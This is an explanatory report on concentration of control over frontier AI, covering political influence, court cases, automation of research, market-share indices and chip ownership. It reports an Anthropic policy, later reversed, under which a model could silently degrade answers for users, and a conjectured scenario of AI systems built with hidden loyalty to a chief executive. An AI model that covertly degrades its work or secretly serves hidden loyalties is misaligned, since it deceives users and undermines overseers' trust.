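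There is less evidence that this political power already protects the companies' profits. Leading the Future wants a federal law against state AI rules, but Congress has not passed one, and the state laws on frontier AI remain in force. New York and Colorado did weaken their laws, but nobody has shown that industry money was the deciding cause.

Zingales doesn't think the circle is inevitable, because it depends on conditions such as the media market, the independence of courts and prosecutors, and campaign finance rules. He credits American reforms with breaking it once. The Tillman Act of 1907 banned corporate contributions to federal candidates, the Clayton Act of 1914 made antitrust law easier to enforce, and the New Deal broke up some of the largest concentrations of corporate power. The Tillman Act matters less today because super PACs can accept corporate money.

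### Models that stay inside the company

People can't object to a model they don't know exists. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public.

Internal use also avoids checks that depend on a model's release, such as customers' choices, California's model reports and the European Commission's power of recall. The main exception is the confidential summary of internal-use risks that California requires.

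A company can also keep secret how a released model behaves. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, discusses an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's responses if a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Many researchers criticised the company for changing the model's behaviour without telling users, and Anthropic reversed course. The critics had no legal power over Anthropic, so publicity seems to have been enough. Outsiders can't influence or count similar policies that remain hidden.

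People outside the companies mostly don't know how far internal models are ahead of released ones. The more alarming possibilities remain conjecture. Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that a chief executive might order AI systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors. If the company later supplied the government, officials could end up relying on systems that secretly served him. Hadshar doesn't claim that anyone has done this.

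Companies have good reasons to keep some details from attackers. 80,000 Hours suggests giving trusted bodies such as Congress and independent auditors access to capabilities that are too dangerous to share widely. Officials would then know more, but voters would have to trust them to act on what they learned.

### Development that outruns legislation

A legislature that tried to respond to a particular training run would almost always be too late. OpenAI's second training pause lasted 11 days, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it, and Illinois's first audits are due a year after that.

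80,000 Hours argues that very fast AI progress could make election cycles too slow to have much influence. Voters would choose representatives based on AI systems that were obsolete before the new members took their seats. Rapid change would also favour those with the best AI systems, who might be the only people able to understand events in time to act on them.

Legislation is slow, and this is well documented, but it doesn't show whether faster laws would have changed any development decision. Legislators can also write rules for models that don't exist yet, as the three states did by setting computing thresholds, or let officials add rules later, as New York did. The hardest case for legislators would be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that one developer pulls far ahead within months. Nobody knows whether this will happen or how fast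 it would be.

Faster AI development weakens some public bodies more than others. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order took two Anthropic models offline without new legislation. If development speeds up, more of the government's influence may have to come from orders like this one from the executive branch, in which legislators and voters have little part.

### Governments that need their suppliers

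A government that relies on a developer's models may hesitate to regulate the developer, because doing so would put its own services at risk. A school system or tax office that has rebuilt its work around a model can't replace it quickly. *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy*, published by Social Europe in April 2026, argues that companies acquire "quasi-governance roles" as their models become embedded in finance, health care, education and public administration.

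Dependence could also make it harder to check what the government has bought. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if one supplier were far ahead, its own systems might be the only ones capable of vetting its products for the armed forces.

The evidence so far is mixed. According to a court brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities, after blacklisting the company. But the Pentagon also started removing Claude from its systems and reached an agreement with OpenAI. A government with several possible suppliers can punish one, even if it could not manage without any of them.

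### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Pentagon used that freedom against Anthropic, which had refused to remove a safeguard. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but the company objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He issued the formal determination on 3 March.

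The government made two designations under separate legal provisions, and courts have ruled differently on them. In August Judge Rita Lin in California found one unlawful, writing that the government had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one.

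The court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use such restrictions to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised by contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar the company from the rest of the federal government.

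Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justifies a blacklisting. On the majority's reading, a developer can face the same risk of exclusion for an openly announced safeguard as for a hidden one.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials warned in a brief that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all (MeriTalk). The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk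 Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The department has a serious democratic argument, because voters elected the president who appointed Hegseth and did not elect Anthropic's management. Many people would want elected governments, rather than companies, to decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. But the department could have responded to a refusal by buying from another company. The designation also stops the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for it, so Anthropic stands to lose much more business by refusing than a single contract.

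If such pressure makes developers drop safeguards, control over those safeguards will pass from companies to the head of a department. Citizens would gain little from the change. The 2018 law at issue in the D.C. Circuit concerns risks in federal procurement and doesn't settle whether the armed forces should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A vote in Congress on those uses would give the public's representatives a say that neither Hegseth nor Amodei could override alone.

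The transfer has not happened at Anthropic, which kept its limits and is still fighting in court. But the case does not fit Zingales's circle well, because the company's wealth did not protect it. AIER, a free-market research institute, had criticised Zingales for overlooking the possibility of a government taking de facto control of companies. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot". Courts have been the most effective outside check so far and can rule against both a company and the executive, but they have reached opposite results in this dispute.

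### The power to refuse work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a coup or a rebellion by AI systems. Its premise is that large institutions serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also have a reason to keep people reasonably satisfied, even when nobody is protesting, because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers.

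AI could weaken the public's leverage over both companies and governments. If a machine can do a striker's job, a strike costs the employer little, and people without wages have less money to withhold in a boycott. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It could also replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order they find abhorrent, with automated systems designed to obey.

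Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive these changes, because a company or country that keeps people in charge of slow decisions may lose to one that doesn't. They also doubt that one institution can fix the problem in another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, this would relieve poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their work or taxes. In their milder scenario, people grow richer as their influence declines, so ordinary economic statistics might not reveal the decline.

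Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a possible scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the technology companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs shapes what people believe and decides foreign policy and investment, so voting no longer affects the most important decisions.

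She regards labour as a special kind of leverage because nobody can seize it. A government can lock workers up, but it can't take their ability to work and use it without them. A person who lives on state payments has nothing comparable to withhold.

Oil states provide the main historical comparison. Hadshar says that oil supplies very roughly 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a stable democracy and the others are not. One explanation is that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which would be encouraging for today's democracies. Another is that its share of revenue from oil never became high enough to undermine democracy. The comparison covers only a handful of countries with different histories, so it can't show which explanation is right. AI could also provide a larger share of revenue than oil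 does in any of them.

Another objection is that retired and unemployed people keep the vote, and governments spend a great deal on them, so people evidently value political equality for reasons besides economic usefulness. Hadshar accepts this but doesn't want to rely on it, because only a minority of the world's population lives in democracies and opinions could change quickly once AI shapes much of what people read. Self-interest could also explain why workers support protecting people who don't work, since most workers expect to retire and may lose their jobs. That motive would disappear if hardly anyone worked.

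Most of this remains a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, they gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

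#### How much AI research Claude leads

The mechanism may reach frontier developers first, because they are automating their own research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, a level of automation it calls AL4. That figure is for August, and the share was under 1% in February. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

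Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and no outsider has published a check of them. The ratings also measure Claude's share of the research work, not its authority. Claude could lead every experiment in a project while people still decided how large the next model should be and when to release it. In September, OpenAI said that people still set the priorities for its automated research. More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed human intervention.

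A rough calculation shows how employees might lose leverage as Claude leads more of the research. Suppose 91% of Anthropic's staff left, the same share of OpenAI's staff that threatened to leave in 2023, and Claude could continue the 26% of the research it leads without them. The walkout would still stop about two-thirds of the work (91% of the other 74%). If Claude led 75%, the same walkout would stop only about 23%.

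The calculation assumes that all work matters equally and that Claude needs no supervisors. In practice, a few people who understand and supervise the systems might become harder to replace while everyone else became easier to replace. Their leverage could grow for a time, but a protest would then depend on far fewer people. There is no evidence yet that automation has caused a frontier developer to ignore an employee protest.

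### Competition and open models

One argument against worrying about concentration is that others catch up quickly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that only three or four companies work at the frontier, but they argue that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, consistently match the frontier of six months earlier.

They give technical reasons to expect this to continue. A developer must increase its computing many times over to gain a modest improvement, so even enormous spending produces only a limited lead. Better algorithms also keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of performance. If that cost halved every six months, then a year later an imitator could match a $1 billion model for $250 million. Companies with the most users don't automatically pull ahead either, because progress now depends less on users' data and more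 on reinforcement learning, in which engineers build virtual environments where a model can practise hard problems.

Goldstein and Salib add that some market power may be useful, because the hope of temporarily high profits encourages companies to innovate. They would therefore leave the industry's market structure alone for now. Zingales also accepts temporary market power, but objects when companies use politics to make it permanent.

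Their argument is persuasive about access and prices, but they deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, on which open models also depend. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that large technology companies are using exclusionary practices to carry their existing dominance into AI. Even if Goldstein and Salib are right about competition, someone who downloads last spring's best model gets no say over how a company trains the next one. They sketch an illustrative future in which AI companies have no monopoly power but are still "immensely powerful".

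Competition gives the public some leverage, since customers, staff and governments can move to a rival. But the spread of open models can weaken regulation. The government could force Anthropic to take its models offline in June, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An imitator that trains cheaply may also stay below the computing and revenue thresholds in the state laws. New York's legislature voted for its law in June 2025. If open models trail the frontier by six months, they reached that month's frontier abilities about a year before the law takes effect.

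### Fewer developers to watch

Concentration might also make AI safer. 80,000 Hours sets out this case, although it counts extreme concentration among the world's most pressing problems. A sole developer would face no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, and fewer people would have access to systems that could help them make biological weapons. Regulators could also inspect five companies more thoroughly than five hundred. Anthropic cited its rivals when it withdrew its commitment to pause training, which supports the point about competition.

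A race to become the only developer could be more dangerous than the present competition, because the losers would lose so much. A law that applies to every developer can reduce the temptation to cut corners without reducing the number of companies. Konwinski takes the dangers of AI seriously but argues that safety depends on many independent researchers finding mistakes, as in medicine and aviation. He proposes a well-funded open research commons, though he admits it would have a smaller budget than the largest companies.

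A small number of companies may be easy for a government to inspect but hard to control. By Zingales's reasoning, the remaining companies would be more able to influence their regulator and have more need to, and the government would have fewer alternative suppliers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that stronger oversight may prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Requiring several independent bodies to approve the most dangerous decisions would reduce both risks, though it would slow those decisions somewhat.

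### What markets and votes register

Defenders of the market can argue that it gives people continuous influence. A developer that builds something nobody wants loses money within months, while voters may wait two years for an election and then choose between candidates who differ on many other issues. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this argument. Consumer spending accounts for around 70% of American economic output, and consumers' preferences guide the work of people they have never met.

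But those preferences count in proportion to spending. A corporation that pays a developer $20 million a year counts as much as about 83,000 people with $20 monthly subscriptions. Customers also mostly judge the product itself, and may reward a helpful model without knowing how the developer tested it. If wages fell because AI replaced workers, the public's share of this influence would fall too.

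Giving voters more influence also has risks. In 1978 Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point against starting a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never produced electricity from nuclear fuel. In November 2026 nearly every local ballot measure on data centres favoured limits. Residents bear the noise and higher bills of a nearby data centre, while most people who benefit from a better medical AI model live elsewhere. A local vote can therefore reject something that would help the whole country.

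Kulveit and colleagues share some of this doubt. They are unsure that direct democracy would satisfy people's preferences better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural change. Citizens can also have influence through legislators, courts and expert regulators, who can weigh national benefits against local drawbacks and revise a decision later. A smaller group of decision-makers can also block something useful. The June order kept two Anthropic models offline for more than two weeks without a public vote.

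## Measuring concentration of control

How concentrated control over frontier AI looks depends on what one counts. Nobody can directly observe how many people would have to agree before a company starts a training run, so researchers mostly measure shares of something more visible, such as sales, users or computer chips. They often combine the shares into the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares:

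HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one supplier's percentage of the market. A market with a single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, while one with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. A company with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, but four companies with 10% each add 400 in total.

Suppose four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, in this case 3.3. If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, the index rises to 3,400 and the effective number falls to 2.9.

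American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves a market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points, as the merger in the example would. From 2010 to 2023 the threshold was 2,500. The threshold is a rule of thumb for judging mergers and was not designed to show how many companies should share control of a technology.

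### The AI supply chain, from models to minerals

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the HHI to compare the layers of the AI supply chain, from the models people use back to the metals in the chips. The paper is a single-author preprint, though its data and code are public. It draws on official mineral statistics, industry reports and market trackers, with values as of July 2026.

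| Layer | Whose shares the index uses | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Companies | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Companies | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Companies | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | Companies | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | Companies | 8,100 | 1.2 |
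| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | Companies | About 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | Countries | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes extreme-ultraviolet machines. Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all high-bandwidth memory, and the largest has about 57% of the market.

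Many sources list the largest suppliers and group the rest as "others". Akimitsu includes this remainder in the size of the market but does not square its share, which in effect assumes that it consists of many tiny suppliers. If a source gave two companies 40% and 30% and put the other 30% under "others", the index would be 2,500. If "others" were a single company, the correct figure would be 3,400. The published values are therefore minimums, provided the shares are right.

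The share figures vary in quality, and Akimitsu labels each with one of four confidence tiers. "Measured" figures come from direct counts or official statistics, and "derived" figures are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" figures are documented estimates with stated assumptions. A "proxy" substitutes for something the researcher could not measure, such as cloud companies' revenue in place of their installed computing capacity.

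Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises from AI models back to raw materials, so public debate about a handful of model developers has focused on the least concentrated part of the chain. The comparison is fair for the chip layers, where the index counts companies throughout, but less so for minerals, where it counts countries and so treats several competing Chinese refiners as one supplier. That makes sense if the worry is that the Chinese government might restrict exports, but it gives a higher score than counting the refiners separately would.

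### Why the same model developers score 500 or 5,000

Measured concentration among model developers is much higher by country than by company. The index for frontier models released in 2025 was about 490 when they were counted by company. The index by developer's country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026.

A simple case shows how both can be true. Twenty companies with 5% each have an index of 20 × 25 = 500. If ten are American and ten are Chinese, each country has 50%, so the same companies have an index of 2 × 2,500 = 5,000 when grouped by country.

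The country figure for 2026 is shaky because it is based on only 23 models released by July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives exactly 5,539. If three of the leading country's 16 models had come from the runner-up instead, the index would have been about 4,700. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68, which gives an index of about 4,000.

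The company figure has a different weakness, which is that it counts each release once, so a small laboratory's only model counts as much as OpenAI's flagship, however capable or popular each is. The sample's definition of a frontier model is also evidently broad, because an index of 490 corresponds to about 20 equal developers, many more than the three or four that Goldstein and Salib place at the frontier.

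The usage index of about 1,150 at least reflects how much people use each model, but Akimitsu took it from one platform, OpenRouter, on one day, 20 July 2026. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one service, so it attracts people who like to switch between them. The data leave out ChatGPT use through OpenAI's own app. The largest provider on OpenRouter had 19% of usage, and Chinese developers together had about 66%.

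### What a chokepoint lets its owner do

High concentration scores for chipmaking matter even to AI developers that never buy from the companies being scored. If ASML stopped supplying machines, chipmakers would eventually struggle to expand, which would set back every developer's plans.

Akimitsu argues that price rises, the usual worry about a dominant supplier, are a minor problem for the minerals. A price rise affects a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the cost by 0.1%. But a manufacturer that couldn't get any gallium might be unable to make the chip. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

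A supplier that can withhold an input has blunt control over development decisions. It can limit how large a model a developer trains, and how soon, but it can choose the model's safeguards only by making them a condition of supply.

The same chokepoints can give public authorities leverage. Akimitsu cites earlier research arguing that governments can regulate computing power relatively easily because they can detect it, measure it and keep others from using it, and because so few companies make the hardware. In 2019, for example, under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. A highly concentrated supply chain can therefore give citizens of the few countries that control a vital step more influence over AI, while people elsewhere depend on decisions in which they have no vote.

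Some of this concentration could change. Akimitsu compares where minerals lie with where companies process them. China holds 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the cobalt, so other countries could build refineries if they were willing to pay for them and wait several years. Concentration in lithography would be harder to change because a competitor would have to master the technology first.

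### Who owns AI chips

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total and Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

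These figures convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, based on maximum speed at a standard kind of arithmetic. A million chips that can each do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 count as 2.3 million "H100-equivalents". The unit is approximate because actual performance depends on the task.

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they buy. Epoch AI therefore works out ownership in several steps:

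1. It estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from the manufacturer's revenue and average prices.
2. It uses Nvidia's statements to investors, which attribute roughly half of its data centre revenue to the largest cloud and internet companies.
3. It divides that revenue among the companies with the help of financial analysts' estimates. These suggest, for example, that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data centre sales in 2024.
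4. It compares the result with each company's capital spending. Meta's spending had grown so fast that Epoch AI raised its share of Nvidia's sales from about 11% to 13% for 2025.
5. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those two companies.
6. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, and reports the middle result and a range.

The estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips can also take months to get from the factory to a working data centre. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the world total by about 5%. Before the correction, it had estimated that the five companies' share rose from about 60% to about two-thirds. Removing 5% from the total would raise a two-thirds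 share to about 70%, so the correction probably explains most of the difference between the old and new estimates. The upward trend appears in both.

By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI had published no ownership figures for a later quarter, and the 2025 figures are quickly becoming outdated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that held throughout 2026, chips sold before 2026 would account for only about 40% of all the computing power sold by the end of the year. The categories may also have to change, because Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of Google's chips in 2026 instead of only renting them.

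Chip ownership looks less concentrated when measured by the HHI than by the five companies' combined share of 71%. Epoch AI's figures put Google at about 25% and Meta at roughly 10%, which leaves 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. As long as none of those three owns more than Google, the HHI comes to roughly 1,200 to 1,500, which is below the 1,800 threshold and equivalent to about seven or eight equal owners. The combined share shows how few companies hold most of the chips, but the HHI also reflects how ownership is divided among them, and no single company comes close to holding half.

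### Who uses AI chips

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train frontier models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, while Google uses much of its own to serve cloud customers and run services such as search and advertising. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave more detailed figures for the five in September.

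| Developer | Middle estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some of those were not yet running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the five used about 51%. The five therefore probably used less than half of the running total.

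OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into a number of chips, based on which Nvidia models were on sale as OpenAI expanded and how much power each one needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives almost the same answer, 1.64 million.

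The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence because it starts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI may have had reasons to skew that number. The memo's figure implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips, or added much of its capacity late in the year. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to estimate how the parent company divides its chips between frontier AI and everything else.

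The five developers' share probably grew in 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, both faster than the 2.5-fold growth in new supply. In an Epoch AI illustration, the two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power and expand it a third faster than the world as a whole, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. It is uncertain whether they can keep increasing their spending at the current rate, because data centres already cost so much that they would need far higher revenue.

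The figures on use also show that the result can depend on how the market is defined. If the market includes only the five developers in the table, the HHI is about 2,200, which counts as highly concentrated. If it includes all the AI computing power in use worldwide, the same five companies contribute only about 330 points. The first figure is suited to studying who can build frontier models, though it ignores any developer outside the five. The second would be suited to studying the market for renting chips.

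### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | Question it helps to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Whose models do one platform's customers choose? | Largest provider 19%; Chinese developers about 66% |
| Ownership of chips, late 2025 | Who could refuse to rent computing power to a developer? | Five hyperscalers 71% |
| Access to chips, December 2025 | Who can train and run large models? | Five frontier developers about 38% of running chips |
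| Capability, September 2026 | Who has the best released model, and how big is the lead? | OpenAI's best model 166, Anthropic's 164 |
| Location of chips sold since 2022 | Which governments have jurisdiction over the hardware? | United States 72%; China about 10% |

The gap between usage and revenue is especially large for China. Chinese developers had about two-thirds of usage on OpenRouter, but according to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese models on OpenRouter are mostly open-weight, which tend to be cheap, and OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market. If those eight companies were the whole industry, OpenAI and Anthropic would take about 91% of the revenue, and the HHI for revenue would be at least 4,100, compared with about 1,150 for usage. Including Google and others would lower the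 revenue HHI, but probably not to 1,150.

Even a company's share of chips depends on which chips are counted. Akimitsu gives one company, evidently Nvidia, about 86% of the market for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold just over 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, or about 65%. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and a measure of chips for sale leaves out many of them.

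Location also matters, because a government can most easily inspect, tax or shut down a data centre on its own territory, whoever owns it. 72% of AI computing power ended up in the United States, and the five hyperscalers own 71%. The closeness of these figures is partly a coincidence, since the hyperscalers also have data centres abroad and the American total includes many chips that belong to other companies.

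How far ahead a company is may be the most useful measure for some development decisions. The capability scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which also reports that the order changes by subject, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leading in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the closed ones, while a later estimate for cybersecurity was six to seven months.

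Capability scores don't show whether a short or long lead is better for the public, since a short lead adds to competitive pressure and a long one weakens customers' leverage. The scores also cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company's real lead may be larger than its published one.

### Economists' objection to reading power from shares

Many economists object to inferring market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, from concentration alone. A company may have gained its share by offering something better or cheaper. In reviewing this literature, Akimitsu cites Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton, who warned in 2019 against reviving that discredited inference, and Carl Shapiro, who argued the same year that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power.

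Suppose the largest company in the earlier example releases a much better model at a lower price, and the shares change from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The index rises from 3,000 to 4,250 even though customers are better off, at least for now. To judge whether the company could later raise its prices, an economist would need to know how easily customers can switch and how quickly rivals can catch up.

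Measuring concentration across a broad market can also mislead. Akimitsu describes research finding that between 1990 and 2014 concentration rose across the United States but fell within local markets. If a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one shop, the chain's national share grows, but the town's residents have more choice. Another study found that concentration in the typical narrowly defined American product market fell between 1994 and 2019.

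Akimitsu replies that each layer in the study is a single production step for which customers have few or no substitutes. This is convincing for lithography, where nobody can buy the same machine elsewhere. It is less convincing for cloud computing, which covers many different services, or for model usage, where two models may be substitutes for one task but not another. The paper acknowledges that it measures concentration of production and processing, which may differ from market power.

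The objection is weaker when the question is who controls development decisions. A company that won its customers fairly and charges low prices may still decide alone what to train and when to release it. But economists' demand for detail still applies, because market share does not show how a developer makes these decisions or who could change them.

### What market shares leave out

A market share treats each company as a single decision-maker, so it doesn't show who makes decisions inside the company. The HHI can also mislead when applied to shareholders' votes. If all the votes at Meta besides Mark Zuckerberg's 61% belonged to many small shareholders, the index would be about 3,720, equivalent to 2.7 equal shareholders, although he alone can decide an ordinary vote. Under majority rule, the size of each share matters less than which groups, called decisive coalitions, have enough votes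 to settle a decision.

Shares also don't show whether separate companies act together. Four independent companies with 25% each score 2,500. If one person controlled two of them, the accurate figure would be 3,750, but a researcher who didn't know about the connection would still report 2,500. Frontier developers have many weaker ties to one another. Google competes with Anthropic but also rents chips to it and owns a stake in it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay another competitor, SpaceXAI, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of a second. Either side could use the threat of ending such a deal as leverage, though the deal doesn't give it control of the other.

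Cooperation between developers can also serve the public, for example if they agree on safeguards that none would adopt alone. Such an agreement affects the HHI only if it changes market shares, and the same is true of a secret agreement to weaken safeguards, so the index can't be used to tell them apart.

For public influence, the most important omission is whether anyone outside the industry can refuse permission. Twenty equal developers would score only 500, but the public would have no binding influence over them if no law applied to their training runs. A single developer that needed a regulator's approval for every large training run would score 10,000, and the public might have considerable influence. In its June order against Anthropic, the US government used a power that nobody could have inferred the day before from figures for chips, customers or revenue.

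## What democracy indices show and what they miss

Unlike market shares, democracy indices cover legislatures and courts, which might be able to restrain an AI developer. But a falling score doesn't necessarily mean that citizens have lost influence over AI. The most detailed index comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Researchers often use its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), which runs from 0 to 1, to track democratic erosion, the gradual weakening of elections, civil liberties or checks on the executive.

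### How V-Dem builds the LDI

V-Dem asks experts, mostly academics, narrow questions about a country they know well, such as whether its government complies with court rulings. They usually answer on a scale from 0 to 4. Five or more experts typically rate each indicator, and their ratings describe the situation on 31 December, according to V-Dem.

Experts don't all use the scale in the same way, so V-Dem can't just average their answers. Suppose one expert gives a country a 2 and another gives it a 3. If the second expert also rates other countries and some invented examples a point higher than the first does, the two probably agree about the country and differ only in strictness. V-Dem's statistical model estimates how strict and consistent each expert is, gives less weight to inconsistent ones, and produces a best estimate with an uncertainty range.

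V-Dem then combines related indicators into component indices, and the components into two larger ones. The Electoral Democracy Index (E) covers freedom of expression, freedom of association, clean elections, the right to vote and whether elected officials hold power. The Liberal Component Index (L) averages legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints on the executive, and equality before the law. The LDI is:

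LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

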